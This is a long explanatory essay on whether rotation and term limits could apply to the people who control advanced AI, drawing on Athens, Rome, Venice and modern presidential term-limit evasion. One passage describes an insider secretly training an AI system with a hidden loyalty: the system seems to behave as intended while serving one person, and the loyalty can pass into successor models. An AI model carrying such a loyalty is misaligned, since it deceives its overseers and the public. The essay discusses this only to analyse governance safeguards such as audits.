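# Rotation and term limits for those who control advanced AI

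## What are rotation and term limits, and who controls advanced AI?

Rotation passes a position of power from person to person at set times. A term limit caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold a position. Republics have used both since antiquity, and most countries with a powerful elected president still restrict how long that president can stay in office. Whether similar rules could apply to the people who control advanced AI is a newer question, and it is harder to state precisely because their power comes from a combination of company law, the state and access to the machines. A holder of control here is a person who can decide, alone or with a few others, how to train, use or share an advanced AI system. Founders, chief executives, directors, trustees and state officials can all be holders.

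### The basic terms

Under rotation, people take turns holding a role, as when the members of a book club take turns choosing the next book. A few states fill their highest office in much the same way. The Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits* (2018), a survey by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, lists Switzerland, whose president serves for one year, and San Marino, where two heads of state serve together for six months. In both countries, they must step down when the term ends.

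A tennis club that lets nobody be treasurer for more than four years has a term limit. If the club also makes a former treasurer wait two years before taking the post again, it has a cooling-off interval, which is a period after leaving a position during which a person may not return to it or take a related one. The interval covers related positions because a treasurer who moves straight into the chair might still sign the cheques. Bolivia's constitution, as it stood in 2004, set a long cooling-off interval for presidents, who could return only once and only after at least one full term had passed.

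Sortition means choosing office-holders by lot, the way many courts call people for jury service. Staggered terms end on different dates, so only part of a body changes at once. A school board with six seats might fill two each year, leaving four members who already know the work.

How strict a term limit is depends on small differences in wording. The Venice Commission sorted the presidential rules it compared into five models. The last column below shows what each model would allow a determined and popular person to do, assuming any required gap between periods in office is a single term.

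| Rule | Examples in 2018 | Most that one person can serve |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Cyprus, Iceland | Any number of terms |
| No consecutive terms | Chile, Peru, Uruguay | Every second term, for life |
| At most two consecutive terms | Brazil, France | Two terms in every three, for life |
| At most two terms in all | United States, South Africa | Two terms |
| No re-election | Mexico, South Korea | One term |

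A ban on consecutive terms makes people leave their position for a time but lets them return later. Whether that is enough depends on what they can do during the gap.

### How a term limit differs from other ways of leaving

A term limit removes people from a position regardless of how well they have done or whether anyone wants them gone, whereas an election lets voters keep someone they like. Franklin Roosevelt won four presidential elections before the United States adopted its two-term rule.

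Dismissing a leader for cause requires an accuser, a reason and enough support for the decision to hold. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Fortune (2023) reported on his return about a week later. A term limit would have needed no accusation, but the staff might have resisted it too.

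A fixed term does not limit how long someone can serve if it can be renewed without end. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, shareholders elect every director every year and can remove a director with or without cause. The yearly vote lets shareholders end a directorship but does not require them to. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as directors since 1998, along with a third nominee who has served since 1998 and a fourth since 1999.

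A promise to leave is weaker still. OpenAI (2024) published emails from 2017 in which Elon Musk, then a co-founder, negotiated over a planned for-profit company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He planned for a board of twelve or more likely sixteen people, on which his influence would fall to about a quarter, but he set no date for this. Two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied that as the company neared its goal he might choose to keep absolute control, whatever he then intended. OpenAI released these emails to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection is hardly neutral. But the objection applies to any founder who promises to leave, because the person who gains from staying also decides when to go.

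### The layers of control

Control over an AI system has several layers, and one person can hold power at more than one of them. Inside a company, shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and other senior managers decide which models to train and when to release them. Another layer is operational access, which need not follow rank. It is the ability to log in, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alter its training or give it instructions that nobody else sees.

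The state has authority over the company as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing the most advanced models, with few published rules, and that export controls had made two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable for several weeks. Officials could go further. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a United States government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. She points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might in effect ban large training runs outside its own project by buying up the necessary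 computing power, without nationalising any company. She adds that whether this would work in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A person can leave one layer and keep their power at another, as Alphabet's founders did. Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* records that Page was Google's chief executive from 1998 to 2001 and from 2011 to 2015, and that Brin was its president from 2001 to 2015. Sundar Pichai, who is not a founder, is chief executive today, but Page and Brin kept their board seats. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal posted by the investor network PRI, puts their joint voting power at 52%, held through supervoting shares (shares with far more votes than their economic stake would give). A term limit on Alphabet's chief executive would change who runs the company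 from day to day, but Page and Brin, voting together, could still choose the directors who choose the chief executive.

Operational access may be the form of control that formally leaving a post does least to end. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how an insider might give an AI system a hidden loyalty by secretly training it to serve a particular person or group. The system would seem to behave as intended while it furthered other ends, and it could pass the loyalty on to models it helps to build. An executive who had done this could resign on schedule, hand in every password and still have AI systems working secretly for them. According to the overview, hidden loyalties may become possible as AI capabilities advance, and audits are a promising defence.

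Those with formal authority may also lack actual control. A chief executive formally answers to the board, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what might follow the first AGI, warns that the head of a private project could outwit, collude with, or ignore the board and the largest shareholders once the system was strong enough. Limiting only one layer of control does not help either, because, as 80,000 Hours observes, more government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

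### Three purposes of rotation

The most common argument for rotation is that it prevents entrenchment, in which officeholders make themselves harder to remove. They can use appointments, money and publicity to stay in office. According to the Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits*, presidential limits exist to protect a fair contest by stopping incumbents from using their position to stay in power. When Colombia allowed presidents a second term in 2004, it added clauses to offset the sitting president's advantages in resources, media access and visibility. A known leaving date weakens such advantages before the term ends, because subordinates have reason to stay on good terms with whoever comes next. The Commission concluded that abolishing the limit in presidential systems is a step back for democracy, since it removes a protection against distorting concentrations of power. This is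 the opinion of constitutional lawyers, based more on comparing constitutions than on measuring outcomes.

Rotation may also make rulers and ruled more equal. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 held that members of the legislature and executive should return to private life at fixed periods, so that "feeling and participating the burdens of the people" would restrain them from oppression. This suggests two arguments for rotation. The first is that people who will soon live under the rules have a reason to make them bearable. The second is that nobody belongs permanently to a higher rank if those who command today must obey tomorrow and those who obey may get their turn. The contemporary philosopher Niko Kolodny's theory of claims against inferiority, that is, against standing below others in a social hierarchy, helps to test this second argument. The argument does not depend on the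 ruler behaving badly, so it would count against even a benevolent permanent holder of AI.

The third purpose is to spread experience of ruling. People who have held office return to ordinary life knowing how decisions are made, what officials can conceal and which excuses are weak. How far this knowledge spreads depends mostly on how many people hold office. San Marino, with around 34,000 inhabitants, installs four heads of state a year, or forty in a decade if none returns. A company that changed its chief executive every five years would add only two people in the same time. A rule for a single top post therefore does very little for this purpose, while large bodies with short terms do much more.

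### How advanced AI could concentrate power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish two kinds of dependence that AI could remove. Heads of state have relied on a small coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company leaders have relied in a similar way on boards and executives. If loyal AI systems can carry out a leader's will directly, the coalition can no longer constrain them, a situation Stead and Hobbs call unitary leadership. Their second term, human redundancy, concerns ordinary people, who have kept a stake in the order they live under because it needed their labour, purchases, military service and cooperation with the law. Automation could reduce each of these needs.

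According to the 80,000 Hours overview, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone organising that many people has to pay them and convince them that the work is at least tolerable, and some may still strike, leak or walk out. An organiser using AI systems instead would avoid these problems, and the people with the best systems would gain most. If AI takes over AI research, the first developer to automate its research could get far ahead of the others, because each generation of systems would speed up work on the next.

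Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 largely because the staff could threaten to leave. But in 2017, in the exchange over Musk's proposal, Sutskever and Brockman had rejected Musk's assurance that their freedom to quit was their greatest power. They wrote that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual.

None of this makes extreme concentration of power certain. 80,000 Hours lists reasons why power might stay distributed: capabilities may level off, competitors may catch up, and voters, civil society and the media will try to keep the power they have if they can tell what is happening. It also grants that a single developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety than several in a race. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain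 why the available means of correction would fail, since concentration alone does not establish it.

Term limits are one such means of correction, and they depend on people whom AI could replace. A president whose term has ended ultimately leaves because soldiers, clerks and bankers stop taking the president's orders. If machines carry out those orders instead, the limit becomes much harder to enforce. The worst case is lock-in, a state in which nobody can change an outcome or a ruler for a very long time.

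### Existing proposals

A limited search in late 2026 found no developed proposal to rotate control of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours lists remedies including audits for hidden loyalties, wider access to the best models and protection for whistleblowers, but not rotation. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a board of technical experts binding authority over a government project, which would limit what the project's leaders may do but would not require them to leave.

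Some proposals use part of this idea. Forethought suggests that a coalition of countries should govern the first AGI project under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. This resembles a sunset clause, which ends a special power on a set date or after a stated event. It limits how long the arrangement lasts, but the same people could in principle run the next one. Forethought holds this suggestion weakly, as an implication of one scenario.

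Some proposals would have members of the public take turns supervising AI, but would leave control of the systems where it is. The closest to rotation is in Frazier (2026), *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. He proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and directives a developer trains its models to follow, and the federal government would buy only models that adhere to one of them. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices, and 500 citizens would serve over a decade. The council's power would be narrow, however. It would choose constitutions but not draft them, developers could ignore it by declining federal contracts, and the same founders and executives would go on running the companies. One Project's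 *How to Make AI* proposes that citizens' assemblies, which it compares to voluntary juries, set the rules for AI. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* would have panels chosen by lot oversee AGI, arguing that random selection protects against capture.

The arguments for and against rotating control itself therefore have to come from the record of limits on political office, the philosophy of equality, company law, and research on how the first holder of advanced AI might keep it.

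## How did Athens, Rome and Venice limit time in power?

Democratic Athens chose most of its officials by lot for a single year. Rome elected its officials for a year, and the system lasted for centuries before a few generals broke it. Venice elected its head of state for life but required most of the officials around him to leave office after about a year, and the republic survived until 1797.

### Selection by lot in Athens

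The Council of Five Hundred handled the daily government of Athens. It prepared business for the Assembly, where every adult male citizen could vote, and supervised the boards of magistrates. According to *Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or one of his pupils in the late fourth century BC, each of the ten tribes supplied fifty councillors, picked by lot for one year. Each tribe's councillors served as a standing committee for about a tenth of the year, in an order also set by lot. Every day a different member of the committee became its chairman, a position nobody could hold twice in his life, and kept the state seal and the keys to the treasuries for a night and a day.

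Athens also chose most of its other magistrates by lot. *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens* (Hansen 1980) starts from the only total in an ancient text, Aristotle's figure of about 700 magistrates at home in the later fifth century BC. The manuscript adds 700 more abroad, but editors distrust that number because a scribe may have copied the first one twice.

Aristotle reports that a man in Athens could serve on the Council twice and hold any other civilian post once, while military posts had no limit. The two years on the Council could not be consecutive. Aristotle also describes a stricter rule, under which no one could hold office twice until everyone else had had a turn. That rule belongs to a constitution attributed to the early lawgiver Draco, which most historians regard as a later invention, so it probably never operated.

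Athenians checked their officials before and after their year in office. To take up a post, a man had to answer questions about his parentage, how he treated his parents, whether he paid his taxes and whether he had served on campaign, and any citizen could object to him. These checks did not test whether he could do the job. When he left, he had to hand his accounts to auditors, whom the city also picked by lot, and citizens could bring complaints about his conduct.

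Only volunteers entered the draw, and sources differ on how much this narrowed the pool. Equality by Lot's *Athens as a democratic precedent* (2017), a post on a blog that favours sortition, argues that neither volunteering nor vetting narrowed it by much. But Hansen (2006), in *Studies in the Population of Aigina, Athens and Eretria*, found that men from families rich enough to pay for a warship appear in the surviving lists of councillors more often than expected from their numbers. This was despite councillors' pay of five obols a day, which made it easier for a poorer man to give up a year.

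### How many Athenians took a turn?

Some of Athens' 500 councillors each year were serving for the second time. Hansen estimates how many from the rule that a man could hold the daily chair only once. An Athenian year had 354 days, with an extra month in seven years out of every nineteen, so the city needed an average of about 365 chairmen a year. Roughly three in four councillors would therefore have used up their one turn during their first term. If more than about 200 councillors in an ordinary year, or about 150 in a long year, had been second-timers, the Council would have run out of men who could legally preside. Councillors were chosen by lot, so the Athenians could not deliberately keep the number of second-timers below this limit, and Hansen infers that it was always well below. He estimates that there were about 100 second-timers a year, which leaves about 400 newcomers.

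Historians have argued since the nineteenth century over whether fourth-century Athens had about 21,000 adult male citizens or about 30,000. The table shows what each figure would imply under Hansen's population model, in which about four in five eighteen-year-olds lived to thirty, the minimum age for the Council.

| | 21,000 citizens | 30,000 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Men turning eighteen each year | about 700 | about 1,000 |
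| Those who lived to thirty | about 570 | about 810 |
| New councillors each year | about 400 | about 400 |
| Share of men reaching thirty who ever served | about 70% | about 50% |

Seventy per cent would be close to everyone available, because the median new councillor was about forty and a fifth of the men alive at thirty had died by that age. A city that small would have had to conscript its councillors, as the historian Eberhard Ruschenbusch believed Athens did. Hansen replies that ancient sources mention men competing for seats, which makes little sense if the local districts were struggling to fill them. Athens also sent perhaps 5,000 citizens to settle overseas in the 360s and 350s, and if its population had been the smaller figure, too few would have remained to fill the Council.

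Hansen's case is strong, but the direct evidence is poor. In 322 BC a new regime took political rights away from the poorer citizens and left 9,000 with full rights. Diodorus, a Greek historian of the first century BC, says 22,000 citizens lost their rights, while the biographer Plutarch says 12,000. Both probably used the same source, and the numbers differ because a copyist added or dropped one syllable. Hansen therefore refuses to rely on either number.

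The share must have been lower in the previous century. Texas A&M University's *Comedy or Census* reports an estimate by Konstantinos Karathanasis of about 60,000 male citizens around 431 BC. If death rates and repeat service were similar then, only about a quarter of the men who reached thirty would have sat on the Council. All these shares leave out women, slaves and resident foreigners. Estimates of the population of fourth-century Attica, the territory of Athens, run from about 150,000 to 300,000, so adult male citizens were somewhere between a tenth and a seventh of the inhabitants.

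Even by the lowest estimate, a very large number of ordinary men had spent a year in the government, so many people knew the rules and had a reason to care about them. Hansen thinks this is why Athens needed no official check on whether a man had already served as chairman. Any citizen could bring a public case, so anyone who cheated risked prosecution by a personal enemy.

The cap depended on having enough citizens. Halimous, a district that owed the Council three members a year, had only about 85 citizens, according to a speech Demosthenes wrote for a man from there. With so few, every man would have had to serve as soon as he turned thirty, and half would have had to serve again. Hansen suspects that the speaker lowered the number to help his case, but accepts that Halimous was short of men and must have pressed people to come forward. In 307/6 BC Athens enlarged the Council to 600, and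 inscriptions from the following century show men serving three times. Hansen concludes that the city had relaxed the limit, partly because the larger Council needed more men and partly, he thinks, because the population was falling.

### Why Athens elected its generals

Athenians elected their ten generals each year and could re-elect the same man any number of times. They also elected a few civilian officials, among whom Aristotle names the military treasurer, the commissioners of the theoric fund (which paid for citizens to attend festivals) and the superintendent of springs. When oligarchs drew up their own constitution in 411 BC, they too let generals and councillors serve again and limited everyone else to a single term.

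No surviving law explains the exemption, but the likely reason is that a bad general could lose an army in a day, while a bad market inspector did less damage and had nine colleagues to correct him. Critics of democracy made the same argument against the whole system. In Xenophon's recollections of Socrates, the philosopher's accusers complain that he mocked the city for choosing officials by lot when nobody would choose a ship's pilot that way.

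Pericles shows how much influence one man could gain through the exemption. Plutarch writes that he served as general for at least fifteen years in a row, roughly from 443 BC to his death in 429. He had nine colleagues and no greater legal powers than theirs. His influence came from winning arguments in the Assembly year after year, and the historian Thucydides, who admired him, thought that Athens was a democracy in name while its first citizen ruled it. Rotation rules did not limit his influence, because it rested on persuasion and on the one kind of office he could keep.

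Athens relied on the threat of dismissal, rather than term limits, to control its generals. The Assembly voted about ten times a year on whether they were doing their job well, and it could remove a general and send him to trial. It did this to Pericles in 430 BC, when plague and war had turned people against him. A court fined him, but the voters soon elected him again. Dismissal worked only when the Athenians were angry enough to use it, and they could change their minds afterward.

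The evidence on elected financial officials is less clear, because Aristotle exempts only military posts from the cap. The best-known case is Lycurgus, who directed the city's finances for about twelve years after 338 BC. According to a biography that survives among Plutarch's works, he held the post himself for the first four years, and when a law stopped him from continuing, he had friends elected in his place and kept running the finances. If the story is true, it is an early example of an official keeping control of a post after a term limit forced him out of it.

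### Annual office in Rome

Roman voters elected two consuls a year, who jointly led the state and its armies and could block each other. The praetors ranked below them and ran courts and governed provinces, followed by the aediles, who looked after the city, and the quaestors, who managed money. In *Cursus Honorum*, a collection of studies on Roman political careers, Pina Polo (2025) counts more than forty elected magistrates a year by the first century BC. None of them drew a salary, which shut out anyone who had to work for a living.

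Former Roman magistrates usually sat in the Senate for life, and the Senate largely decided domestic and foreign policy. A consul who stepped down after his one-year term therefore joined the other former consuls in the Senate's senior rank. The annual limit prevented any one senator from keeping command of the state, but it left the Senate as a group in charge.

Rome added further rules over time. According to the historian Livy, a measure of 342 BC stopped anyone from holding the same office twice within ten years. The lists of consuls show early breaches, so either the date is wrong or the Romans often ignored the rule. For a time, Rome could suspend the rule in an emergency and then restore it. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen notes that the Romans suspended it in 217 BC, while Hannibal's army was in Italy, and applied it strictly after the war. Around 151 BC, Rome banned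 second consulships altogether.

The *lex Villia annalis* of 180 BC set minimum ages for the higher offices and, according to Mommsen, also fixed their order and required intervals between them. These rules fairly reliably made ambitious men wait their turn. Corvinus' *Lex Villia Annalis* (2018) gives the likely ages as 36 for an aedile, 39 for a praetor and 42 for a consul, but no ancient source states them directly, and some older handbooks put each a year later. Most historians treat the law as the start of a fixed career ladder, but Hans Beck argues in Pina Polo's volume that Roman careers kept shifting and never followed such a system.

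In an emergency, a Roman consul named a dictator at the Senate's request. The dictator outranked everyone else but had to step down within six months, and by custom he was expected to leave sooner if he finished the task. According to a popular Roman story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and gave up the dictatorship on the sixteenth day. The office fell out of use after 202 BC.

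Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated in 1912) also describes a censor, Appius Claudius, who refused to leave office when his term ended in about 310 BC. Censors kept the register of citizens. They had once served for five years, but a law of the fifth century BC cut this to eighteen months. Appius argued that the law bound only the censors in office when it passed. He was opposed by a tribune, one of the officials who could protect a citizen from other magistrates. The tribune praised the law because five years was long enough to make the office tyrannical, and he ordered Appius's arrest. Six of his colleagues backed him, but the other three sided with Appius, which was enough to keep him in office. The rule was well known, but it failed because the tribunes who had to enforce it could block one another.

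### How the Roman limits gave way

Rome's most harmful exception to the one-year limit on consuls seemed harmless when it was introduced in 326 BC. The consul Quintus Publilius Philo was besieging a Greek city near modern Naples, and his year was about to end. Changing commanders in the middle of a siege seemed foolish, so the people voted to let him keep command of his army after leaving office, as a proconsul ("in place of a consul"), until he had finished. Pina Polo notes that such extended commands became common from the second century BC, when Rome had overseas provinces to govern and too few magistrates to send. Commanders abroad might then stay with the same soldiers for several years, even though the consuls in Rome still changed every year.

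Gaius Marius then broke the limit on the consulship itself. In 105 BC two migrating northern peoples, the Cimbri and the Teutones, destroyed a Roman army at Arausio in southern Gaul. Marius had already been consul in 107 and had just won a war in Africa. The voters made him consul for 104, although he was absent and the law forbade a second term. Plutarch writes that they drove away objectors. They chose him again for 103, 102 and 101. Fear of invasion explains the four consulships from 104 to 101, but it hardly explains his next one, in 100, because he had beaten both peoples by the summer of 101.

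Marius had also enlisted men without property, who hoped for land when the war ended. The Senate gave them no regular pension, so they depended on their general to get them land. Many historians now think this change in recruitment was less sweeping than earlier historians believed, because Rome had already been lowering the property qualification for decades. Even so, by the 80s BC some soldiers could expect more from their commander than from the government that had appointed him.

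Lucius Cornelius Sulla was the first Roman commander to lead his army against Rome. As consul in 88 BC he held the command in a rich eastern war, until a tribune persuaded the assembly to transfer it to Marius. When Sulla told his soldiers, they feared that Marius would take other troops and that they would lose the plunder. According to the historian Appian, all but one of Sulla's senior officers deserted him when he marched on the city, but the soldiers followed him. The vote had legally ended his command, but nobody in Rome was strong enough to enforce it.

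After a second civil war, Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit. He restored the old rules that set a fixed order of offices and a ten-year gap between consulships. When Lucretius Ofella, one of his own officers, stood for consul without having held the lower posts, Sulla had him killed in the Forum. Sulla then resigned, in 81 or 79 BC depending on the reconstruction. His laws did not stop others from following his example. Pompey became consul for 70 BC while his army waited near the city, although he was well under age and had never held any of the lower offices.

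Julius Caesar reached permanent power through a series of extensions. After his consulship in 59 BC he received a five-year command in Gaul, and in 55 his allies had it renewed for another five. He wanted to move straight from this command into a second consulship, but his opponents insisted that he first give up his army and come home as a private citizen. Historians usually explain that he wanted to avoid being prosecuted by his enemies while he was out of office, although some doubt that a trial was his main worry. In his own account of the civil war, Caesar presented himself as the one who respected the limits, because he had waited the lawful interval after his consulship of 59 and could hold the office again in 48.

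In January 49 BC, Julius Caesar crossed into Italy with troops. He was dictator for eleven days that year, to hold elections, and then for a year from 48. In 46 he received the dictatorship for ten years, and early in 44 he took it for life. A group of senators stabbed him to death about a month later, but they could not restore the limits on time in power because the next contenders also had armies.

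Each step had a lawful form, usually a vote of the people, and the body that could pass a limit could also exempt someone from it. The position of those who received exemptions changed between Hannibal's war and Caesar's. The generals of 217 BC depended on the Senate for money and recruits and had peers of equal standing. By 49 BC, Caesar had a fortune from conquest and an experienced army that had served under him for years.

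In 23 BC Augustus, Caesar's heir, stopped holding the consulship every year. He kept the powers that mattered, above all command of the provinces with most of the legions, without tying them to any office. Romans went on electing or appointing consuls for centuries, but this rotation no longer decided who held power. Livius' *Cursus honorum* describes the old posts under the emperors as prestigious but meaningless sinecures.

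### The Venetian doge

Venice did nearly the opposite. Its highest official, the doge, kept his office for life but lost his power. Early doges were nearly monarchs. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Trefler and Puga (2013) found that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge. In 1032 a silk merchant, Domenico Flabanico, won the office after a revolt against the ruling family. From then on a doge could not appoint his own successor and had to consult judges. After a doge was murdered in 1172 following a failed naval expedition, the leading merchants set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Trefler and Puga attribute both changes to long-distance trade, which had made enough merchants rich that together they could stand up to the ruler.

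The Great Council then controlled the doge through his oath of office. Each new doge swore to a written list of promises, and whenever a doge died, a committee revised the list before the next election. The archivist Da Mosto (1937) describes in *Doge* how the restrictions grew. A doge could not leave Venice without permission, own estates abroad, accept gifts, open state letters unless his councillors were present, or answer an ambassador before agreeing the answer with them. His relatives could not accept gifts or paid church posts. From 1501, after each doge's death, a panel of inquisitors examined whether he had kept his promises.

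Because the committee tightened the rules between reigns, it did not have to take anything away from a sitting doge, and every candidate had to accept the new terms to get the job. A doge still had some influence, since he presided over all the councils and could propose a law in any of them without asking permission. An able one could do a good deal by persuasion, as Pericles had.

The doge of Venice could not resign without permission, but he could be forced out. The Council of Ten, a security committee whose members served for one year, removed Francesco Foscari in 1457 after he had been doge for 34 years. Da Mosto counts only one doge who tried to rebel against the restrictions, Marin Faliero in 1355, and the Ten had him beheaded.

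The electors also kept reigns short by choosing old men. Under the system of 1268, nine stages of drawing lots and voting produced the forty-one electors who chose the doge. London Review of Books' *Politics in Renaissance Venice*, a review of a book by historian Robert Finlay, gives the average age at election between 1400 and 1600 as 72. In the weeks before the 1618 vote, a 63-year-old candidate was seen walking with a stoop, hoping to look older.

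Smith, Crowley and Lequizamon (2018), in *Long Live the King*, treat death as an informal term limit. They note that a powerful ruler can abolish a formal limit but not old age. Scholars dispute when the practice began. Smith and colleagues connect the shorter reigns with particular events in Venetian history, and Merelo's *It's a Doge's Life* (2023) tests that claim. CRAN's *Using dogesr to work with Venetian doges tenures*, a guide to software for analysing the reigns, finds the clearest break in 1297, when the leading families began to close the Great Council to newcomers. An informal limit like this also lasts only as long as electors want it. They chose Foscari when he was about fifty, and he lived decades longer than they expected.

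### Short terms on the Venetian councils

The officials around the doge changed often. His six councillors served one-year terms so that they would neither build up personal power nor come to depend on him, as History Walks Venice explains. The strictest rules, listed in Da Mosto's *Consiglio dei Dieci* (1937), applied to the Council of Ten, which the Great Council created in July 1310 to deal with the aftermath of a conspiracy. Members had to be over forty, could hold no other office and served for one year, and no family could have two members on the Council at once. They then had to stay off the Council for a year, later two, even if they had joined only the day before the annual renewal. Three of the ten acted as heads each month and could not do so again the next month.

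Da Mosto's account shows that these rules did not stop the Ten from gaining power as a body. The Ten began as a temporary commission, which the Great Council repeatedly extended and made permanent in 1455. It had a secret fund for which it answered to nobody, and it expanded from policing into finance and foreign policy. No member could dominate it for long, but its powers kept growing because each year's members inherited whatever their predecessors had gathered. Term limits restrict individuals, but an institution can still take over other institutions' powers while its members rotate on schedule.

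The Great Council, a larger body, acted to curb the Ten. In serious cases the Ten sat with additional members, fifteen by the sixteenth century, whom the Great Council had to approve every year. In 1582 it refused to confirm any of the fifteen, and the group died out before anyone formally abolished it. Reforms in 1582 and 1628 took the mint and other business away from the Ten. The reforms worked only in part. Da Mosto finds that the Ten tended to overreach throughout their history, and in the eighteenth century a still smaller tribunal, the State Inquisitors, absorbed most of their powers.

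Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue in *Constraining Elites* that constraints on an elite work only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that they hold without an outside power to impose them. The Venetian constraints they name include dispersed power, complicated elections, term limits and oaths of office. Competition for seats probably helped enforce the term limits, since a man who overstayed was keeping a place that others wanted. Seats also came up often, so a patrician who lost one could expect to compete for another soon. The Rulers of Venice database records more than 60,000 elections between 1332 and 1524, or over 300 a year.

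But all of these people came from one class. Between 1297 and 1323 the leading families made membership of the Great Council hereditary, in what Venetians called the *Serrata*, or closing. Trefler and Puga studied 8,178 seats on the Council from the decades before this and found that established families had been losing ground to new ones. The closing stopped that and let the nobles keep the best of the overseas trade for themselves. The families that had dominated the Council before 1297 were still at the centre of trade and marriage alliances in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

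Power was also uneven within the nobility. The University of Oxford's *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice's Parliamentary Culture* describes the patricians as republican, because each had one vote and the rules were meant to stop anyone from gaining undue influence, but also oligarchic, because they inherited their seats. According to the London Review of Books, an inner circle of grandees dominated the Senate and courted poorer nobles for their votes every day in the square outside the palace. A grandee whose year on one council had ended could usually find a place on another while he waited to become eligible for the first again.

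### Exempt posts, enforcement and who got a turn

All three republics exempted some people from their limits on time in power, usually for continuity or skill. The Athenians kept good generals in office, and the Romans extended commands in the middle of wars. Venice wanted a permanent head of state but gave the doge little to command, and when he did lead a fleet, two of his councillors went with him. The danger of an exemption depended on what the exempt person could do with it. Pericles had to persuade citizens who lived in the same city and could dismiss him, while Caesar was away in Gaul with an army. For advanced AI, the nearest equivalent of the Roman command is probably operational access, which a person can also keep after losing a title.

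The limits lasted where the people waiting for a turn could act against someone who would not leave. In Athens, any citizen with a grievance and access to a jury could do this. In Venice, the other patricians could, because they controlled the elections, the courts and the guards. Roman senators had just as strong an interest in seeing Caesar step down on time, and the law was on their side for much of the dispute, but they had no army that could beat his. Roman practice may also have given him a reason to stay, since a commander was safe from prosecution only while he held his post. If leaving office exposes people to their enemies, a term limit needs enough force behind it to remove those who refuse to go.

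How widely each city shared power depended much less on the length of the term than on who could hold office. One year was the normal term in all three. Athens drew about 400 new councillors a year from all the male citizens over thirty who put themselves forward, which spread experience of government through a large part of the citizen body. Rome's two consuls a year came from wealthy families, very often ones that had produced consuls before. Venice moved far more people through office than Rome did, and faster, but hardly any offices were open to the great majority of the city's inhabitants, who had no seat on the Great Council and no prospect of one. Rotation there protected the nobles from each other. If the chief executives and directors of a few AI companies took turns in one another's posts, that would count as rotation, but power would stay within a small group, as it did in Venice.

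## Do modern term limits hold when leaders want to stay?

Most modern presidents who reach the end of their permitted time leave on schedule, but those who have tried to stay since 2000 have succeeded about two-thirds of the time. They changed the rule or found a way around it, and none simply ignored it.

### The two-term custom in the United States

The US constitution originally let a president serve any number of terms. Thomas Jefferson disliked this, while Alexander Hamilton thought a limit would tempt former presidents into mischief. George Washington left in 1797 after two terms, and Jefferson later did the same. In 1839 John Quincy Adams called the practice a "tacit subsidiary constitutional law".

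Only parties and voters could enforce the two-term custom for American presidents. Theodore Roosevelt tested it in 1912, when he ran again after finishing William McKinley's term and serving one of his own. During the campaign, a man shot him and called the shooting a warning against third terms. Roosevelt survived but lost the election. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. As with Marius in Rome, a war helped persuade voters to keep a leader they knew.

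After Roosevelt's death, the Republicans introduced the Twenty-Second Amendment, and the states ratified it in 1951. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, or more than once after serving over two years of someone else's term. It exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it.

The Twenty-Second Amendment limits how often a person can be elected president, not how long they can serve. The Bulwark argues that a two-term president could therefore run for vice president and take over when the new president stepped aside. Other lawyers reply that the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible for the presidency from the vice presidency. The two sides disagree about whether someone who cannot be elected president is also ineligible to be president. The question became more practical in 2025, when the Trump Organization sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and Donald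 Trump suggested that he was open to a third term (Mulholland 2025, *The Twice and Future President*).

### How many leaders try to stay

*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) compares how long constitutions allowed leaders to serve with how long they actually served. Of the 644 heads of state since 1875 who were subject to a term limit, 292 left before reaching it, 281 left when they reached it, and 71 stayed past it. About one in five of those who reached their limit therefore overstayed.

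This method misses leaders who tried to stay and failed. It would count Manuel Zelaya of Honduras as having left early, although soldiers flew him out of the country in 2009 because they suspected him of planning to extend his rule. To include the failures, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, took every country that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000 and looked at each time an incumbent's last permitted term ran out, up to August 2018. This gave them 234 cases in 106 countries. For each country, they used news reports and scholarship to find out what the leader had done.

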